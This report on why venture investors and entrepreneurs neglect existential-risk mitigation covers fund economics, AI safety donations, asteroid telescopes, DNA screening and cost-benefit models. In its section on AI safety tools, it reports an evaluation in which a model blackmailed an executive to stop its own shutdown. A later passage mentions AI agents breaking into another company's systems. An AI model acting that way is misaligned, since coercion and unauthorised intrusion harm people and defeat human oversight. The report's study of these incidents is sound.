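# Why entrepreneurs and investors neglect existential-risk mitigation

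## What existential-risk mitigation is and how new companies are financed

Existential-risk mitigation is work that lowers the chance of human extinction or another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People in this field search for asteroids, develop vaccines against diseases that have not appeared yet, and try to keep dangerous technologies under control. Few of them work for companies with private investors.

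Most private money goes to things other than existential-risk mitigation. Venture capital, which is money that specialised funds put into young companies in exchange for shares, came to $515.8 billion in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies received 82.7% of it, according to the funds' trade association (NVCA, 2026). This report examines the claim that entrepreneurs and investors favour products that have paying customers now or will soon, and put little into preventing the worst disasters. The claim is only about private money. Governments and donors do pay for prevention, and some companies sell it.

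### Extinction, and disasters short of it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. His definition, which appears in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe could therefore either kill everyone or leave people in a condition they can never escape, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. "Extinction risk" refers only to the first outcome.

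Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, which differ, for instance, on whether to judge an event by its outcome or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a war leaves ten thousand survivors with a slim chance of rebuilding, and they rebuild anyway. The war was an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects at the time, but not if judged by the outcome. This distinction matters a good deal in ethics but little to someone selling a vaccine, because the buyers are the same under either definition.

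The line that does matter runs between existential catastrophes and global catastrophes, meaning worldwide disasters from which humanity could recover. The Black Death killed about one European in three, and Europe recovered. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh put the difference into a formula in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

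W is the welfare of humanity over all future time, and E denotes an expected value, since the future is uncertain. The term c_t is how much people consume at time t, u is the wellbeing they get from it, and ρ is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A pandemic or a depression lowers c_t for some years before it recovers. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so every later term in the sum is 0.

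Leigh cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics for about 3. These are one careful person's judgments. They can't be calculated from past events the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire (about 1 in 300 a year, Leigh notes), because there is no record of past human extinctions.

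### Four things that mitigation would supply

Asteroid detection is the easiest form of existential-risk mitigation to picture. In 2005 the US Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. Astronomers missed the deadline. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts progress at 43% of the goal, with another 30 years to go at the current rate. To find more of these objects, NASA plans to launch an infrared space telescope no earlier than September 2027. It will detect dark asteroids, which reflect little visible light but glow in the infrared. According to NASA's mission page, *NEO Surveyor*, it will also see objects that approach from the direction of the Sun, where glare hides them from observatories on the ground. NASA expects a five-year survey to find at least two-thirds of the undiscovered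 objects larger than 140 metres. An object of 140 metres could level a city but would not come close to causing human extinction, so much of the telescope's benefit is protection against disasters that humanity would survive.

Vaccines and protective equipment make up a second group. A broad-spectrum vaccine would work against a whole family of viruses, including undiscovered ones. A vaccine platform is a production method that makers can adapt quickly to a new pathogen. Masks, suits and air filters work against almost anything that spreads through the air. All of these are preventives, products that people buy before the harm occurs. Their breadth matters because, as Leigh argues in the Australian Treasury lecture, an engineered pathogen may not resemble any natural one. Stockpiles also matter. Leigh recalls that by early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing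 capacity to respond quickly to COVID.

Another form of mitigation is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, often online. Leigh retells a case in which researchers ordered fragments and assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 over roughly six months. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Suppliers in the United States did this voluntarily until a policy of 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, describes the policy. Researchers with federal funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The rules phase in over 340 days.

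The federal DNA-screening rules do not cover people without federal money, and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to close that gap (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says industry support for binding rules helped the policy gain momentum, and recommends expanding the set of outside companies that do the screening. A private industry therefore already exists in this part of existential-risk mitigation. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 target of more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers, which shows how far the industry still has to go.

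The last group is safety tools for AI. Evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous or is inclined to, ideally before it is released. In one that Leigh describes, the AI company Anthropic had a model handle a company's email in a simulation. The model found evidence that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the same scenario, most other leading models chose blackmail most of the time. Interpretability tools examine a model's internal computations to work out why it gives the outputs it does. Monitoring tools track what a model does while it is in use.

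### How a venture fund works

A founder building a company around one of these products needs money well before the product earns any. Banks want collateral and regular repayments, which a new company with an untested idea can rarely offer. Venture capital is the main alternative for companies that hope to grow very large. Lerner and Nanda (2020) report in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that under 0.5% of American firms receive it, although venture investors had backed 47% of the non-financial firms in their sample that went public between 1995 and 2018.

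Staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describe a venture fund as an entity that pools money from many investors, often called limited partners. An adviser, commonly called a venture capitalist, invests the money in companies in exchange for equity. The limited partners are typically institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. They pay the venture capitalist an annual fee, often 1.5% to 2.5% of the money under management, plus a share of the profits, usually 20%.

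Lerner and Nanda give the fund's standard term as eight to ten years, with one or more extensions of a year or two. The managers have about five years to invest the money and the rest of the term to recover it by selling the fund's shares to a larger company or on the stock market. In practice the end date slips, and the law firm Cooley describes funds that liquidate after 10, 12, 15 or more years. Even so, a company that will find its first customer in twenty years is of no use to such a fund, however much it might benefit the world.

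Most of the companies in a venture fund disappoint. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of all gross returns. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and its stake was worth over $4 billion by the time it sold in 2005. Another firm, Bessemer, passed on Google after one of its partners reportedly avoided meeting the founders.

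Better judgment does not seem to prevent this. Kerr and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.1 between the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave companies when they first invested and what those companies later returned. Because winners are hard to spot in advance, a fund needs each company to have some chance of becoming enormous. In AVC's *Loss Ratios In Early Stage VC*, the venture investor Fred Wilson expected about 40% of the investments in one of his funds to end up worthless or nearly so, and still called it the best fund he had worked on.

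Investors limit their losses by paying in stages, and Kerr and his co-authors show why with a small calculation. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, and is otherwise worth nothing. It is worth $100 on average, so anyone who funds it outright expects to lose $10. The investor could instead run a test first. The test has a 10% chance of a good result, after which the project's chance of success is 10%. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor spends the $110 only after a good result, when the project is worth $1,000 on average and the expected gain is $890. Before the test, that prospect is worth a tenth of $890, or $89, so the investment has a positive expected return if the test costs less than $89.

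This approach depends on having a cheap test that reveals a lot. Lerner and Nanda argue that this draws venture money towards software, where a company can release a product and quickly see whether anyone wants it, and away from fields such as clean energy and new materials, where finding out takes longer and costs more.

### Who is paying, and what they want

Five parties can put money or effort into prevention, and they want different things.

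A founder puts years of work into a single company and may care about its purpose as much as its profits. Investors spread their money over many companies and owe their limited partners a return. Even a fund manager who worries about pandemics has this duty, because the money belongs to other people, such as pension savers. Customers pay for what a product does for them, which may have nothing to do with human survival. A hospital, for example, buys masks to keep its nurses at work.

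Donors can pay for benefits to strangers without asking for anything in return. Lerner and Nanda note that philanthropic organisations have financed early, high-risk vaccine research, including work on COVID-19, in the hope that private investors would invest later. Unlike other funders, a government can tax people to pay for a telescope, or create customers for another organisation's product, as the American DNA policy may do for screening companies. It must also consider voters and its budget.

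Four terms from economics help distinguish these interests. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A street lamp is a public good because it lights the pavement for everyone who walks past. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a bonfire drifting over a neighbour's washing. Social value is what a product is worth to everyone. If a gardener drains a pond full of mosquitoes, and each of the 20 households on the street would have paid $50 to be rid of them, the job has a social value of $1,000. Private return is the part of that value that the seller and any investors collect. If only the pond's owner pays the $50, the private return is $50 minus the cost of hiring a pump.

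Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good, but the products that protect it vary in how far they are public goods. A mask mainly protects the person who wears it, and a shop can refuse it to anyone who does not pay. A warning about an incoming asteroid is much closer to a public good because, like the light from a street lamp, it is hard to withhold from people who have not paid.

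There are seven explanations to test for why so little private money goes into prevention, and several could hold at once:

- Survival benefits people who never pay for it, so a seller of prevention collects only a small part of what it is worth.
- Venture investors want markets that are large and quick to prove, and prevention looks to them like neither.
- Governments are often the main customer, and a company that depends on their budgets and priorities is a risky investment.
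- No investment can pay out if everyone is dead, so financial markets cannot reward anyone for foreseeing extinction.
- Those who create the risks can lose no more than they own, so they buy too little protection against damage far larger than that.
- A disaster that somebody prevented leaves nothing to see, so buyers and voters give little credit or money for it.
- People respond to the loss of billions of lives hardly more strongly than to much smaller losses, so the size of the stakes does not move them to pay.

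## How much money goes to prevention, and who provides it

Donors expect to give close to $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. They give much less to pandemic protection, and governments do most asteroid detection. There is no single set of accounts for existential risk, so estimating a total means combining figures from funders who count different things.

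### What donors give to AI safety

The most useful running list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small funder, last updated on 1 November. The entries for the 13 funders listed add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice because some of the funders give to each other.

Most of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These are five of the largest entries:

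| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | For 2025, published grants from two funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the programme also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly other people's money, given on Longview's advice; the 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page since removed |
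| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | For 2026, a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly AI, with some other causes |

At least four defensible figures exist for Coefficient Giving's AI giving in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million, for technical research only. Its public grants database shows $324.3 million for its main AI fund, but omits some grants. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), also from Coefficient Giving, gives $351 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which is work such as training people to enter the field. Manifund adds $85 million from the second fund to the $324.3 million, for a total of $409 million.

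The $351 million was double the $168 million of 2024. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Some of the committed money will be spent in later years. For example, the latest grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's page lists 88 grants in 2025, totaling $34.33 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be its only backer. In the main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million. Moskovitz, whose fortune is also behind the largest funder, is paying $29.03 million, nearly half of the round's money.

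The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the major new funder. It put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of "AI resilience" (Associated Press, 2026). In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in that area. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients.

Governments and companies appear in Manifund's notes mostly as minor grant-makers. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private donors. In America, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up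 a safety fund of "$10 million+" in 2023 and seems to be winding it down. These figures exclude the running costs of government institutes and the salaries of safety teams inside AI companies, which could well exceed the donations.

### The comparison with building AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is roughly 400 times the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give to AI safety.

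The ratio is not very informative because capital spending pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Even the AI spending mostly serves purposes other than building the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Other comparisons produce very different ratios. American AI companies raised about $427 billion in venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to the trade association's figures, which is some 230 times what donors expect to give the whole field in a year. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same nine months, according to the investor research site Sacra, or about ten times the donors' total. Adding together venture funding, AI companies' spending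 on computing and cloud providers' spending on data centres would be a mistake, because the same dollar can appear in all three. An AI company can raise it from a venture fund and pay it to a cloud provider, which then spends it on a data centre.

By any of these measures, far more money goes into building AI than donors put into making it safe. The true ratio could be ten to one or 400 to one, depending partly on how much is spent on safety, which is harder to measure than spending on development.

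### Where safety work ends and product work begins

Even for donations, the total depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only research aimed at risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a similarly strict definition, and its scenario model starts from $220 million for 2025, well under half the sum of Manifund's entries for that year. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, at least twice the strict count for 2025.

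Safety spending is even harder to measure inside an AI company. Suppose an engineer spends a year training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably. The work lowers the chance that a more capable successor will do something nobody asked for, but it also improves the product, so the company would probably have paid for it even without worrying about catastrophe. Developers may spend billions on safety if all such work counts, but they may spend less than donors do if only work that no customer would pay for counts.

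Some organisations are also hard to classify. Coefficient supported Theorem when it was a research non-profit developing ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. Theorem is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. Its tools might help contain a dangerous AI system, but a bank might also buy them to reduce bugs in its software.

Counting publications is one way to gauge companies' safety work without relying on their accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes an attempt that collected the titles of companies' research outputs and used a language model to judge whether each one was about safety. The method's obvious weakness is that a title does not show how many people or computers a project used. Comparisons between companies can also mislead because, as the paper points out, Google DeepMind's record comes from an index of papers, while those of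 OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts chosen for the company website.

Company filings are not much help either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company about to sell shares has good reason to make its safety work look like ordinary engineering.

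### Pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The priorities include protective equipment, buildings in which diseases spread less easily, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and faster development of drugs and vaccines.

Governments spend far more than this on biological threats. The US national stockpile of drugs and medical supplies alone received close to $1 billion for 2024. Much of that buys protection against anthrax or smallpox attacks that humanity would survive, and any estimate of the share that counts as existential-risk mitigation would be arbitrary. Companies also fund vaccines and masks, usually for diseases with an existing market.

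Few donors fund work to prevent nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Longview runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but, as Manifund notes, publishes no figure for it. Government spending is almost impossible to classify, because people who believe deterrence keeps the peace would count spending on nuclear submarines as prevention, while those who want disarmament would count it as adding to the danger.

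Asteroids are the simplest case, because NASA pays for most of the work. In December 2022 it committed $1.2 billion over several years to developing its infrared telescope for finding asteroids. Toby Ord, whose estimates for AI and engineered pandemics appear above, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about 1 in a million. Public spending is not proportional to existential risk. It may instead reflect concern about smaller impacts that could destroy a city, or how easily voters and legislators can picture the threat.

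### The donations that may follow the AI boom

Much more money may be coming, at least for AI. The best-known projection is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added the OpenAI Foundation's stake, then worth about $220 billion, to the wealth that Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to give away, for a total of roughly $370 billion. If donors give away 10% of that each year, charities of every kind would receive about $37 billion a year. That figure would approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and the donors gave faster.

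Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has used a figure of about $40 billion a year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes this as essentially the same model. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls a 10% payout "not a crazy assumption" but warns that the whole estimate depends on the value of two volatile companies.

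Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 showed how volatile charitable funding held in shares can be. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) tracks the value of three pots of shares: a charitable fund that the company owns, the shares its employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions. Together they were worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading, at $95 a share, and $144 billion four days later. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

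The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The promise is not legally binding, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell some of the shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until the spring of 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). No one knows which causes will benefit, and global health and animal welfare charities are already courting the same donors.

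PierreChuzeville tried to estimate AI safety's share, counting only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders as sources. In the central scenario, annual funding jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. The field could use only $920 million of the 2028 money well, and about $20 billion would be left unspent by the end of 2032. The $920 million figure looks low, given that Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, although some of that is for later years and the model uses a narrower definition of safety. PierreChuzeville calls the estimate a scenario, not a forecast, which seems right. The estimate predates the listing, and small changes in its assumptions move the results by hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

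Even if most of this money arrives, spending on AI safety will remain small compared with spending on building AI. But donors who care about existential risk now hardly neglect it. Ord estimates that AI poses about three times as much existential risk as engineered pandemics, and in 2025 Coefficient gave more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. None of the OpenAI Foundation's three main programmes is about nuclear war or asteroids, so the new money could widen the gap between funding for AI safety and for those risks.

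This funding could also disappear when people most want it. TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their value. Redwood Research, which runs on grants from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If AI shares collapsed, donors would have less to spend on investigations like that one.

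### Why a small total may still be enough

A risk that gets little money is underfunded only if more money would reduce it enough to be worth the cost. The comparison with climate philanthropy does not show whether it would, because replacing the world's power stations costs more than almost any research programme.

The effect of an additional dollar is better evidence of whether prevention is underfunded. Coefficient Giving claimed in October 2025 that it could usually point outside donors to AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects its main funder was paying for. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from an appeal for donors. Part of the advantage also depends on who is giving. For example, a conservative policy group may gain more from a conservative donor's money than from the same sum from the main funder, whose fortune comes from Facebook.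 Applicants also want more funding than they receive. A $1 million grant round that Manifund hosted in 2026 drew 581 applications and funded 33, though the rejected projects were not necessarily good ones.

Money also does not seem to be the main thing missing. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, AI safety in its early years lacked talented people and a clear idea of what to do, and a bigger budget would not have fixed either quickly. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving said its main limit was its own staff's time, and its grant-makers make the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after it recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation itself.

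Part of the shortage in AI safety, then, is a lack of entrepreneurs, and donors have begun to seek them out much as venture investors do. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, in stages called pre-seed, seed and scale.

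## Why sellers collect little of what survival is worth

Unlike a founder who lives on grants, a founder with venture money needs customers. Most of the people who benefit from existential-risk mitigation will never be customers, because they get the benefit whether or not they pay.

The argument goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced the term. The paper describes reductions in existential risk as global public goods, which markets may undersupply. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom added that most of the beneficiaries have not been born. Even a world government that taxed everyone alive would collect from only a small fraction of the beneficiaries. Future people might gladly pay enormous sums for a little more effort today, but they have no way to pay people living now.

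The argument also applies to governments. *Existential Risks* (2017), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom then directed, predicted that individual nations would underinvest for the same reason. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an American programme protects everyone equally, about 96% of the people it protects live elsewhere.

Andrew Leigh states the problem as an inequality in the Australian Treasury lecture:

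MSB(M) > MPB(M)

M is the amount of mitigation. The marginal social benefit (MSB) is what everyone together gains from a little more of it, and the marginal private benefit (MPB) is what the person or organisation making the effort gains. MSB is larger partly because other countries benefit. If one country makes its laboratories safer, its neighbours are safer too, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. Business rivals also benefit, since they can copy a safety technique that a competitor paid to develop. The rest of the difference is the benefit to future people, if their lives count. Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue for damages.

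The inequality alone proves little, because it also holds for a front garden that the neighbours enjoy, and people still plant gardens. A seller cares about how large the gap is and whether the part they can collect covers their costs.

### Dangerous capability and defensive capacity

Leigh's lecture also tries to explain why the gap is worse for prevention than for the technologies that create the danger. It treats the probability of extinction, p, as depending on two quantities. A is the stock of dangerous capability and D is the stock of defensive capacity. More A raises p and more D lowers it. Mitigation can work through either:

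dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The left-hand product is the effect of holding back dangerous capability, for example by restricting who can order the DNA of a dangerous virus. The right-hand product is the effect of building defences, such as a vaccine platform. Both are negative, so both reduce the risk.

In biology, A includes cheaper DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design, while D includes rapid diagnostics and disease surveillance. In AI, A includes more powerful and autonomous models, and D includes research on controlling them. Leigh argues that companies and states have strong reasons to increase A, because capability brings them profit or strategic advantage. Their reasons to increase D are weaker, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and later generations. A company can cut off customers who stop paying for access to a powerful model, but if it delays a dangerous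 release, it loses sales and the people it protects don't have to pay for the protection.

A defence can find a market if it protects its buyer, but will struggle to if it mostly protects strangers. Leigh says that people are often better at "inventing the rifle than the gun safe". Shops do sell gun safes, though, because a safe keeps the owner's guns away from thieves and the owner's children. The distinction between capability and defence therefore doesn't fully explain what sells.

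It can also be hard to tell whether a technology reduces risk or adds to it. Leigh concedes that better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, notes that some of the people most worried about existential risk even oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because someone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it.

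### A telescope with nothing to sell

Finding asteroids is much closer to pure defence, since knowing an asteroid's path does not change it. It is also about as pure a public good as exists, so one attempt to pay for it privately is worth examining.

The B612 Foundation, a non-profit, wanted to build an infrared space telescope called Sentinel. Its leading figures, the former astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart, argued that only a telescope in a Venus-like orbit would have the field of view to find most of the dangerous asteroids. In 2012 the foundation signed an agreement with NASA in which neither paid the other. NASA would give technical advice and let Sentinel use its tracking facilities, and B612 would give its data to the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. B612 planned to start development in November 2012 and launch in December 2016.

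B612 did not raise the money it needed, and it never built the telescope. Motherboard's *NASA has cut off the group that wants to save us* estimated the cost at $450 million, and Scientific American reported that the project needed roughly $30 million to $40 million a year to stay on track. B612 had less than $1 million in total assets at the end of 2013, according to a tax filing examined by SpaceNews. NASA ended the agreement in 2015 because development had not begun. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* quoted a B612 spokesperson as saying that fundraising was going well but was hard and was taking longer than expected.

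A commentator's post on the blog Behind the Black, *NASA pulls funding from private asteroid hunter*, blamed the lack of any clear way for investors to make money, and said that B612 had raised only $1.6 million from private sources. That would be about 0.4% of Sentinel's cost, although Motherboard described the total as unclear. The diagnosis seems right for investors. Sentinel would have produced only information, which B612 had promised to give away. Selling it by subscription would hardly have worked better, because if one subscriber learned that an asteroid was heading for Brazil, the news would be public within hours.

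But B612 was mostly asking for donations, so Sentinel is better evidence about donors than about investors. There are other explanations for the failure. Lu said that large private space projects had always struggled to raise money, whatever their purpose. NASA was also considering a rival telescope, NEOCam, at the time, and a donor who expects the government to pay has less reason to give. NEOCam later became NEO Surveyor, which NASA is now building. Asteroid detection did get funding, but NEO Surveyor will launch more than ten years after the date B612 had planned for Sentinel.

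### What survival is worth to people alive now

Sellers might also earn little from prevention because people don't value it much. Economists can check this by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call that sum the "value of a statistical life", and American government agencies use figures of around $10 million or more when they decide, for example, whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost.

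Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this method to extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, although the money buys a chance to live several more decades. How much of it a country should actually spend depends on whether spending works. Jones derives this rule for the best share of income, s, to spend on mitigation:

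s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years of consumption. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

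That first calculation is deliberately cautious. In the full model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The spending is so high because the model values lives as the government already does. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. Adding one future generation, the same size as today's population, raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

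Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In most of those where it was zero, the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and the other inputs stayed the same, no spending would be justified.

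One per cent of American GDP is close to $290 billion, or more than 150 times what donors worldwide expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Even someone who thinks Jones's average is far too high could conclude that people alive today would want more prevention than they are getting.

The economist Danial Lashkari questioned several of Jones's assumptions in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Jones had motivated the approach by comparing AI with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Lashkari replied that COVID-19 was plainly killing people and the costs of responding were well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also asked whether private decisions about AI are inefficient, and what the spillovers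 are. Jones's model can't be used to answer this because it has one representative person choosing on everyone's behalf. It shows how much is worth spending, but not how much less people would spend if each decided alone. Jones thinks the externalities are huge and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. In Leigh's terms, such a tax would restrain A and pay for D.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimated the chance that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI would kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity eventually recovered. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a disaster at about 1.85% over the next decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

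Shulman and Thornley then priced a package of measures for the US government to take over ten years. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, AI safety research and a national network to check wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the whole cost immediately and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance, reduces it to $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of that, which is still more than the package would cost.

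The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one of every thousand. They call that a low bar and think 0.5 points more likely. But the estimate is still a judgment, and on their most cautious assumptions, the package stops being worth its cost to living Americans if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.08 points.

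Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, the chance in any year is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Divided among 330 million Americans, the whole package would cost about $1,210 per person and be worth about $1,960 to the average person. But no company could sell it at that price, because each person does better by not paying, whatever the others do. Someone who paid $1,210 alone would be buying one 330-millionth of the package, and the extra safety would be worth far less than a cent to them. Someone who paid nothing while everyone else paid would still get the full $1,960 of benefit.

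A government can solve this within its borders by taxing everyone, but the same problem arises between countries. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

### Value and price in the COVID-19 pandemic

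All of these figures are about disasters that have not happened. For COVID-19, a real catastrophe, we can compare what a preventive was worth with what its sellers charged.

In early 2021, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated the value of the world's capacity to make vaccines. They assumed that the pandemic was doing $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost GDP, to allow for illness, death and lost schooling. They then calculated how much sooner more capacity would let the world vaccinate 70% of its people. They counted vaccines in courses, each containing all the doses one person needs.

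| Yearly capacity (billion courses) | Total benefit ($ trillion) | Added by the last billion ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

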